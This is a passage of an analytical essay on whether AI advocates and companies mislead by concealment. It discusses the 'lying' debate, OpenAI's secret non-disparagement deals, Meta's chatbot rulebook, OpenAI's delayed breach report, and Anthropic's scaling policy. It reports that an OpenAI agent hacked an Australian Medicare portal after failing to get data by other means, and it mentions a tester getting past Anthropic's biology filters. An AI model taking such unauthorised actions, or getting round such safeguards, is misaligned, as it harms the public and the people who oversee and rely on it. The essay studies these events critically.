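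Leahy and Alfour answered that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to false ones are lying, whatever their intentions. Their main example was responsible scaling policies. They claimed many supporters privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop, but were much more vocal about the policies. As a result, they said, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue towards AGI. They also thought each person who kept quiet made it harder for everyone else to speak out.

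If people did keep telling Leahy and Alfour this, some listeners had formed a false impression of what safety researchers believed. But the two were describing private conversations, mostly with people they did not name. They singled out only one person for staying silent, Paul Christiano, whose organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had promoted the policies.

Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. He had also been open about the danger on video. ControlAI, a group that campaigned against responsible scaling policies and whose director also worked at Conjecture, had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a clip in which he put the chance of an AI takeover at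 10–20%. A colleague saw the truck as an attack on him, while others thought it quoted him fairly. Either way, it would have reminded cautious people that opponents can use a frank statement about risk against the person who makes it.

Other commenters disputed what supporters of the policies believed. One argued that only pausing large training runs might do little good, and that a sufficient pause would require something like asking the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. He said that if he ran the United States, he would slow development considerably, but would mainly introduce safety standards like those in responsible scaling policies because international coordination was weak. Someone can therefore sincerely oppose a halt now but want one if every country would cooperate. Such a person is not hiding a higher standard by supporting a conditional policy, though they could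 still be hiding how much danger they think remains.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Leahy and Gabe's post objected to the word "lying". He wrote that people would normally call hiding a belief this way misleading, and that the harsher word forced opponents to defend themselves against a loaded charge. He also argued that promoting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they do not misrepresent their preference elsewhere.

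Most philosophical definitions of lying support him. A few writers, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying, but Leahy and Alfour went further by treating intention as irrelevant. "Deception" would have been easier to defend, since Chisholm and Feehan thought people could deceive by omission and without meaning to. But the choice of word matters less than it seemed to in the argument, since a lawmaker who votes for a weak law because nobody mentioned its main defect has the same complaint whether the omission is called lying or deception.

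Another objection was that nobody can have a general duty to volunteer their beliefs. One commenter gave the example of taking an iron supplement once a week. If he does not mention it in a short conversation, people will wrongly assume that he takes none, but he has not lied to them. He appealed to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described saying what is relevant as one of the unspoken rules of conversation. This is a good reply to the broadest version of the accusation. It does little to defend a developer that testifies on a weight-security bill without mentioning its belief that the bill would not secure the weights, because that belief is about the subject of the testimony.

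Another commenter thought people should say clearly if they expect a catastrophic risk, but should not have to endorse a pause. In his view, climate scientists helped their cause by saying that climate change was real, while campaigners hurt it by pressing scientists to support cutting back economic growth. The distinction between stating a risk and endorsing a policy is helpful because officials can weigh policies for themselves, but may have no way to learn what a developer's engineers know about its models unless they are told.

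### Advocates who work with governments

Some people who agreed with much of the accusation still sympathized with advocates in Washington. In habryka and OliviaJ's *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture, said she had become more sympathetic since moving there. She had heard secondhand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned the risk of human extinction, and other staffers had told her the subject would be poorly received. Explaining how AI might take over the world also took a long time. She was tempted to mention extinction briefly and then talk about bioweapons or cyberattacks, which were closer to the policies she was recommending.

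One secondhand story is weak evidence that candour reduces influence. But unfamiliar ideas are hard to explain in a short meeting, and *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* treats that difficulty differently from active concealment. OliviaJ leaned towards accepting that advocates could leave extinction out of some meetings, but she disliked it when someone who thought a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely spoke of "some chance" of one. habryka was sympathetic to people who struggled to explain their concerns, but not to those who asked friends to hide their beliefs or their links to the AI safety community. He accepted secrecy for dissidents under an authoritarian regime, or for gay people in a hostile society, because they have good reason to expect unreasonable treatment. He did not think this excuse covered someone who merely thinks the public's suspicions are mistaken. He also warned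 that once people discover such concealment, their trust is extremely hard to regain.

OliviaJ observed that advocates often say AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that governments should balance innovation with safety. She would not call that lying, but she thought it did not sound like the words of someone who fears that everyone might die. An organisation can therefore give a false impression of its beliefs through tone alone, even when it mentions the worst risks.

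Eli Tyre, who had spoken to a number of people in AI policy, counted it as a lie if someone directly asked about the risk of an AI takeover gave an answer that implied a lower risk than they privately believed. He guessed that some of the people he had met would answer that way, but admitted that he had no specific evidence.

Commenters tested Tyre's standard on a Senate hearing. A senator had raised "apocalyptic" risks from AI and asked about both the danger and its timing, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, said he did not know. One commenter thought this might qualify as a lie under Tyre's standard. Another thought Matheny was expressing uncertainty about how soon advanced AI would arrive. A third said he had avoided the question, which was hiding rather than lying. Nobody in the discussion established what Matheny believed. The case shows that it is hard to prove a vague answer was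 dishonest, even with a recording.

Alfour later defended the broad use of "lying". He defined a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, including by omission, misdirection or even accident. He defined a liar as someone who does this regularly. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, and that people may protect their private lives. But he thought standards should be far higher where human extinction is at stake. He also argued that honest people can spread falsehoods for a group, because the group has already prepared answers to the reasonable doubts they have when they join.

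That clarification makes his position more reasonable and the accusation milder. If someone can lie by accident, calling a policy adviser a liar no longer implies bad faith, but most readers will still hear it that way, so by his own definition the word is likely to mislead. His account also leaves open who has to be able to predict the false belief. It seems unfair to blame speakers for a belief they could not reasonably have foreseen, but the standard would be worthless if they could excuse themselves by never thinking about their audience. A sensible middle course is to ask what the speaker would have expected after a few minutes' honest thought about that audience.

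### Four tests

The dispute yields four practical tests for an organisation whose public standard is lower than its ideal: whether the audience will predictably form a false belief, whether the organisation states the higher standard when asked, whether its policy would survive disclosure, and who relies on the statement.

Suppose the invented developer tells a legislative committee that the bill on published plans "strikes the right balance". Most members would conclude that the company considers a published plan adequate, so the statement fails the test of predictable belief. Calling the bill "a first step that would not stop a foreign government" would easily pass. If the developer says only that it supports the bill, the result depends on the audience. Carson imagines two cynical negotiators who each expect the other to misstate their limits, and he thinks that neither is vouching for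 the truth of "That is the highest I can go". Experienced legislators may likewise assume that a company's request is an opening position, but they are less likely to discount what its engineers tell them about how thieves steal weights. The developer could check how listeners will understand its testimony by showing a draft to a few outsiders and asking what they think the company believes.

The company's promise is more likely to mislead readers than its recommendation. People who read that the company protects its model weights against criminal groups will assume that it protects every copy, but a fifth of the servers holding the weights lack that protection.

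Suppose a committee member asks whether the bill would keep the weights safe from foreign intelligence services. To pass the test of direct questions, the developer has to say no. Replying that the bill would greatly improve transparency fails the test because, although true, it does not answer the question. The developer may say it does not know only if that is true. It also has to give everyone the same answer, which rules out the selective candour that de Lazari-Radek and Singer allow in their charity example. It can refuse to say which servers lack protection, as long as the wording of the refusal does not suggest that all of them are protected.

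The disclosure test can be applied by imagining that a newspaper prints the company's internal memo on the bill. If the memo says that the company wants protection from foreign governments but supports the bill because nothing stronger can pass this year, the recommendation passes. Some lawmakers may be annoyed, but few could say that the company had cheated them. The same recommendation fails if the memo tells staff to avoid the subject of foreign governments in case the committee writes a stricter law that the company would have to obey.

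Reliance matters because, as Carson puts it, a liar invites others to trust a statement and then betrays that trust. The committee relies on the developer for facts about weight security that it cannot easily get elsewhere. The public relies on the promise about criminal groups, and a regulator might decide not to inspect the company because of it. One commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post imagined an AI disaster after which experts admit they had expected one, and the government demands to know why they never said so. The developer would have no good answer if a foreign state's thieves stole its weights and the committee then learned what the company had believed all along.

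### Where the tests conflict

An organisation can pass the test of answering direct questions honestly because nobody asks any. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most policymakers have never heard of AGI or the extinction risks it might bring, and that policy organisations worry too much about respectability. If he is right, a promise to answer honestly when asked protects the best-informed legislators but does little for the rest, who are the most likely to misunderstand a modest request.

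Disclosure can fail in a similar way. The developer might describe its ideal standard on page 60 of a published policy document and then tell the committee only that it supports the bill. A leak would reveal nothing new, but the committee would still get the wrong idea if no member read that far.

The disclosure test can also be too strict. Suppose the developer would accept outside audits of its security if lawmakers insisted, but doesn't tell them so during negotiations over the bill. It would lose its bargaining position if they found out. But its silence need not give anyone a false belief about the danger, and lawmakers know that companies rarely volunteer their final offer.

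Disclosing that 20% of servers lack protection creates a different conflict. The people who rely on the developer's promise have a strong interest in knowing about the shortfall, but a public list of the weak servers would help thieves. The developer can avoid most of this conflict by withdrawing the claim of full protection, saying publicly that the work is unfinished, and giving the details to officials who can keep them confidential. The need for secrecy does not justify leaving a false claim in place.

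When the tests disagree, whether a statement misleads should usually depend on whether it predictably creates a false belief, since the other tests are meant to catch that harm. How much a company must do to correct the belief then depends on how much people rely on the statement. After a careless remark at a conference, the company may only need to answer the next question honestly, but when it testifies on a bill, it should raise the bill's main weakness without being asked. It would still not have to say what law it considers ideal. If it tells the committee that a published plan would not stop a foreign intelligence service, the members can decide for themselves whether to ask for more.

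## Deliberate concealment in AI companies' records

*Concealment* means deliberately withholding information to keep people from learning something they have reason to want to know. It is a more serious charge than keeping an opinion private, as a developer does when it backs a weak security law but wants a stronger one. Proving concealment requires showing what the company told the public, what was true internally, and who chose to hide the difference. Outsiders rarely see that much evidence, but leaked documents and a parliamentary inquiry have exposed much of it in three cases.

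### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

People who signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement also promised to keep its terms "completely confidential", according to extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tried to work out who had signed. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have done so, and listed several who had since taken senior jobs in AI policy or in testing models for danger. Their silence therefore couldn't show whether they had serious complaints about OpenAI.

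OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Documents that Vox published on 22 May made his claim not to have known hard to accept. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled the equity, and under those papers departing employees lost their equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that plainly stated the same condition. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

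Altman's signature proves that he had the chance to know about the clause, but he may not have read it. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov alleged that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov made the allegation in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI while working for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so it needs support from other evidence.

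Whatever Altman knew, OpenAI's staff were still using the threat that spring. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks to review the documents, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him he could not take part in future sales of it. Employees of a private company have few other chances to sell, so he might never have been able to sell his stake. Altman's statement that nobody had lost vested equity would still have been true. If Altman knew about this second threat, his statement was an example of paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, but Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat. An OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they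 worked.

OpenAI gave way within a week. It told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, removed the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and apologised again, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It released people from existing bans unless it had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees. One former employee noticed that OpenAI's email allowed criticism of the company but did not clearly allow any mention of the agreement, and asked for permission before telling anyone about the release.

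The agreements may have suppressed less criticism than their wording suggests. In a comment on the post, a former employee who later worked at METR said they had signed one but assumed reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed. They thought ordinary confidentiality agreements and the informal ways AI companies can punish critics did more to keep people quiet. Soon afterwards, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind made a similar complaint about confidentiality in an open letter, which Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed. But outsiders could not judge how much the ban on criticism mattered while OpenAI kept it secret.

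This is the clearest of the three cases, because OpenAI wrote the secrecy into a contract and attached a financial penalty to breaking it.

### Meta's chatbot rules

When Meta introduced its AI features in 2023, it presented them as carefully prepared. In *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), Meta promised safeguards before launch and warned that the models might sometimes produce inappropriate replies. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey that October, Meta (2023) said it was proud to help people try new technology safely, and that its AI would give everyone who used it, "teens included", new ways to have fun.

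Reuters later obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff and contractors used to decide which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters report of August 2025, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. A chatbot could also comment on a child's attractiveness, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

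The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. The rulebook showed that at least some of these conversations were not malfunctions, because a contractor who followed it would have had no reason to mark a romantic reply to a child as a fault. A parent who had read only the news report could have blamed a malfunction, which Meta had warned was possible.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children, and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, but would not release the updated rules. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reported that the public learned about a later version from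 another leak, to Business Insider. That October, Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. It also said that Meta was modelling its AI's replies to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and over.

The evidence that Meta meant to conceal the passages is weaker than the evidence against OpenAI. Companies seldom publish their instructions to contractors, and nobody has shown that anyone at Meta hid the passages because they would alarm parents. They may have been a mistake that went unnoticed in a 200-page document, though that is harder to believe when several departments approved it. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft of the rules and asked who had approved them and how long they had been in force. Without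 those answers, nobody can tell whether the rules already existed when Meta made its reassuring statements in 2023.

Meta noted in the document that the rules did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. Its ideal standard may therefore have been much higher, but that did not protect children, because the chatbot only had to meet the minimum.

### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

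Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) hacked into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent hacked the portal after it could not get the data it needed from other sources.

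Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to trace what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reported that Australians heard about the breach only in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it.

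The email was fairly frank. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, had read parts of some internal files and had created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reported that the model had consulted credentials. It remains unclear which account is right.

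Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The email counts against the idea that OpenAI meant to hide the breach permanently, but it also shows how completely the government depended on OpenAI to come forward. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quoted Kwon as also explaining that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

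The Australian government was also slow. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. OpenAI was responsible for the first four weeks in which the public did not know about the breach, and officials for part of the time after that.

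OpenAI's excuse is less convincing because its delay put Australia at risk. The portal stayed online with the same weakness until Services Australia took it down on 15 September, and anyone else could have exploited it in the meantime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported the home affairs minister's estimate that attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about 10 hours. OpenAI could have warned the agency at once and sent the details later. It has since told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which shows that it can act faster.

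The delay was a serious failure, but the published evidence does not establish that OpenAI intended to hide the breach from Australia. HeadTopics also reported that Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before OpenAI sent the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. If he did and said nothing, the case that OpenAI deliberately concealed it would be much stronger.

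According to HeadTopics, the agent's hack broke no Australian law then in force, and OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they could decide whether to report such incidents. In November, Albanese announced that reporting would become compulsory, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

### Redactions that Anthropic has to announce

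Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep information about risk private, and they can be open about withholding it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version for reasons such as obeying the law, protecting its intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from people who could exploit it, or protecting individuals' privacy. It must disclose that it has made each redaction and aim to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

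Readers of such a report know that it is incomplete and roughly why, so they can trust it less or ask questions. OpenAI's secret agreements gave outsiders no such warning. The post on non-disparagement canaries tried to provide one by asking former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so publicly. Other former employees' silence would then become more noticeable as more people spoke up.

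The reader cannot tell whether the missing passage matters. A redaction justified on security grounds could cover a supplier's name or a serious weakness in the company's defences. The duty to disclose also applies only to material that Anthropic wrote down and then removed, so the public report gives no sign of a concern that was left out of the full report.

Anthropic's policy therefore requires that at least 200 employees receive the full report. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. If it does use a non-disparagement clause, it promises not to forbid anyone to reveal that the clause exists. These promises rule out the kind of secret ban on criticism that OpenAI imposed, but they don't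 remove the ordinary confidentiality duties that the former OpenAI employee at METR considered a bigger obstacle.

Outside reviewers can receive the full report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and publish their opinion of the redactions. Anthropic only has to arrange such a review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent an outside reader from meaningfully judging the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, decide whether the redactions are that serious. The trust can also ask for a review at other times, but that review may be private. For most reports, then, the public has to trust Anthropic's choice of what to remove. Anthropic says its previous report already disclosed its redactions.

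### How concealment differs from a higher private standard

| Case | What people did not know | How the truth compared with the public impression | Who was exposed to harm | Whether the company admitted withholding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented developer that backs a weak law | It wants a stronger law | The company's view was stricter | The public, if the weak law is inadequate | No |
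| OpenAI's exit agreements | Former staff had promised not to criticise it | Worse | Former staff, and people who relied on their silence | No, and it barred signatories from saying so |
| Meta's chatbot rules | The rules allowed romantic talk with children | Worse | Children | No |
| OpenAI's delay in Australia | Its agent had hacked a government portal | Worse | The Australian government | No |
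| Anthropic's redactions | The contents of some passages | Unknown | Depends on the contents | Yes |

The direction of the gap between practice and public statements matters most. Peter Singer gives more than he publicly asks of others, so the difference harms nobody who follows his public advice. If a developer quietly runs stronger security than it has promised, its customers are better protected than they expected. But when parents believed Meta's assurances, their children faced a risk that the parents had not knowingly accepted, while Meta benefited from looking careful.

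It also matters whether the company is hiding an opinion or a fact. Legislators can form their own opinion of a security law, but they could not have worked out what was in Meta's rulebook or OpenAI's records of its test runs.

The three cases are not equally bad. Albanese described the Medicare hack as minor, and OpenAI eventually reported it. Meta's case is more serious because its rules put children at risk, even though there is little evidence of intent. Admitting that something is missing is also not always enough. If Meta had published its rulebook with the section on minors blacked out, parents would have had a reason to worry, but the rules would still have allowed its chatbots to flirt with their children.

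### A company that thinks its product is riskier than it says

Suppose a developer says publicly that its new model is safe, but its chief executive privately thinks there is a serious chance the model will help someone make a biological weapon. At first sight this resembles Singer's position, because the hidden view is stricter than the public one and is an opinion about the future.

The developer's case is more like Meta's rulebook than Singer's in the way that matters, despite its resemblance to Singer's. Singer's readers lose nothing by not knowing how much more he thinks they should give. The developer's audience believes it is safer than the developer thinks it is, and would bear the harm if the developer were right. The developer's opinion also rests on tests that outsiders cannot run, so hiding it deprives them of evidence.

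The developer might reply that its staff disagree about the risk, and that they would stop writing down alarming guesses if it had to publish them all. This is a good reason not to publish employees' private estimates, but it does not justify telling the public that the model is safe when the people who approved its release think otherwise. Those people could publish their own assessment and say that some staff consider the risk higher, while leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

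A company can also play down a risk without saying anything false. Suppose ten companies sell similar models to equal numbers of people, and there is a 5% chance each year that someone will use one to cause a catastrophe. If one company withdrew its model, most would-be attackers would switch to another, so the chance might fall only to 4.9%. The company could truthfully say that its model adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. But this statement would leave out the yearly chance that an attacker causes a catastrophe with that company's own model, which is about 0.5%, five times as high.

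In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If a comparison with other companies plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

The promise sets no figure for a "significant" risk, so Anthropic could keep it while describing a danger more mildly than many readers would. Outsiders also cannot compare a published assessment with what the company's leaders privately believe. The employees who receive the unredacted reports are better placed to notice a difference, if the leaders have written down their real views.

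## How Anthropic separated its commitments from its recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a single list of the safeguards needed to keep the risk from powerful models acceptably low, and it promised to follow that list. It then kept the promises it thought it could honour whatever its competitors did, and turned the rest into recommendations for the whole industry. Readers can now compare the commitments and recommendations in one table, but critics say Anthropic broke a promise by making this change.

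### The 2023 promise and its revisions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying such models if it could not install the safeguards in time.

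The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it had already recognised in 2023, when it made the promise, that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time they were needed, everyone would see the danger and governments would help.

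Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the work on version 3.0. He explains the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post that gives his own views rather than the company's. He says the original policies had three aims: to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He adds that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core aim.

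Anthropic loosened parts of the policy several times before 2026. In October 2024, it stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and instead required staff to argue that the model was still far enough below it. The company also allowed six months rather than three between rounds of testing. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted to a few small breaches of the first version. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

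In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it developed models at the current one. That May, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. But it kept its central promise, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on all the leading developers, so if one company paused to build safeguards, less careful rivals might simply take the lead. Anthropic thought it would then lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

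In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a review of the new policy for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. Anthropic had also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks the policy covered, without explaining why.

Anthropic also changed its policy on AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 has no such threshold. Two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic wrote in its log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report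 on that model's potential for sabotage anyway. Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it, which could raise suspicion. But the log entry supports the company's complaint that nobody could say exactly where the threshold was.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Two of these revisions, versions 3.1 and 3.4, changed the remaining threshold for automated research. Models now cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling is a demanding test because progress compounds. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. In July, Anthropic added that models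 would not meet the doubling test if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady. The company admitted that the threshold had been hard to define precisely.

### Plans and recommendations in one table

The policy now has a table with a row for each dangerous capability. One column gives Anthropic's plan as a company, and the next gives its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". The table below condenses version 3.4 and adds what Anthropic expects to achieve.

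| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
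| Replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | A similar argument that covers well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 | It makes no prediction |
| Sabotage work it is trusted with, making a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that models will not do this | Yes, but without a guarantee |
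| Automate or dramatically speed up top-level research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test models' behaviour and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves | It expects to lead the industry, but cannot guarantee how safe such models will be |

Anthropic describes the recommendations as what it would take across the industry "to keep catastrophic risks reliably low", which is very close to an ideal standard. Most companies leave outsiders to guess at their ideals, but readers can compare Anthropic's stated ideal with its commitments using public documents. For two of the four capabilities, Anthropic expects to do what it recommends to everyone else, so the separation matters most for the other two, new weapons and automated research.

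In its recommendations, Anthropic mostly asks developers for arguments rather than particular safeguards. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration works. Developers could choose how to make a model safe, but would have to convince someone else that they had succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, so it wants third parties to judge all frontier developers. Until such judges exist, each developer decides whether its own argument is strong.

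### Novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. To develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, the team would normally need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design to release.

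Anthropic adopted this definition in May 2026. In February, it had set the threshold at models that could significantly help such groups with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May threshold covers less destructive weapons, but a model has to contribute more to cross it. A model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing its leading specialist might have crossed the February threshold but not the May one.

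Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. ASL-3 protections include classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also hires people to attack its safeguards, pays outsiders who find weaknesses, and looks for signs of new attack methods. Other ASL-3 measures protect the model weights from theft, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems.

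The safeguards on use are meant primarily to stop attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise. The security measures do not have to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working under pressure from a foreign state. Anthropic accepted these limits because it reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk it was then guarding against came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards.

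The recommendation is much stricter. A developer should show that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to reliably get past its safeguards or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly equal to SL4, the RAND level that should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. It adds that the right level depends on which dangerous groups remain outside a credible system of regulation. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries", which slightly overstates it, since RAND reserves protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations for SL5.

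The company's plan therefore covers more subjects, but its protection may not be strong enough to stop the attackers in this row. In comments on Karnofsky's post, a tester estimated that finding a general way past Anthropic's biology filters had taken about 40 person-hours. The company then fixed the weakness. Another commenter noted that an attacker who has to send many trial requests is easier to catch. But a team with millions of dollars could pay for far more than 40 hours of work, and if it stole the weights, it would not have to get past the filters.

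Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and tell policymakers how to detect and respond to them. That could save many lives, but only if governments act on the advice.

Anthropic and Karnofsky cite RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" as evidence that one company cannot meet the strictest standards. But Anthropic recommends SL4, so RAND's view of SL5 does not settle whether Anthropic could have promised SL4. Karnofsky also makes a more relevant argument. He sees no plausible way to secure a model's weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting products so severely that the effect would be similar. He gives no separate estimate for SL4, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the recommendation is impossible and how much is possible but very expensive.

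### Public goals and regular reports

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document alongside version 3.0. One, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will publicly grade its own progress. Early goals included unconventional "moonshot" research projects on security, a method of attacking its own models that finds more weaknesses than hundreds of outside testers do, and proposals for laws that become stricter as the risks increase.

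Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. If it misses a goal, no rule requires it to stop training or selling models. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure. He thinks the old promise worked in much the same way, because staff knew leaders had publicly backed a goal, but few dropped everything else to meet it.

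On 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching the moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for those projects. These results are real but modest, since a company can launch a security project or write a report without yet being more secure. The log, last updated on 26 May, lists no missed goals. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the policy has Anthropic report failures in the other new document, the *Risk Report*.

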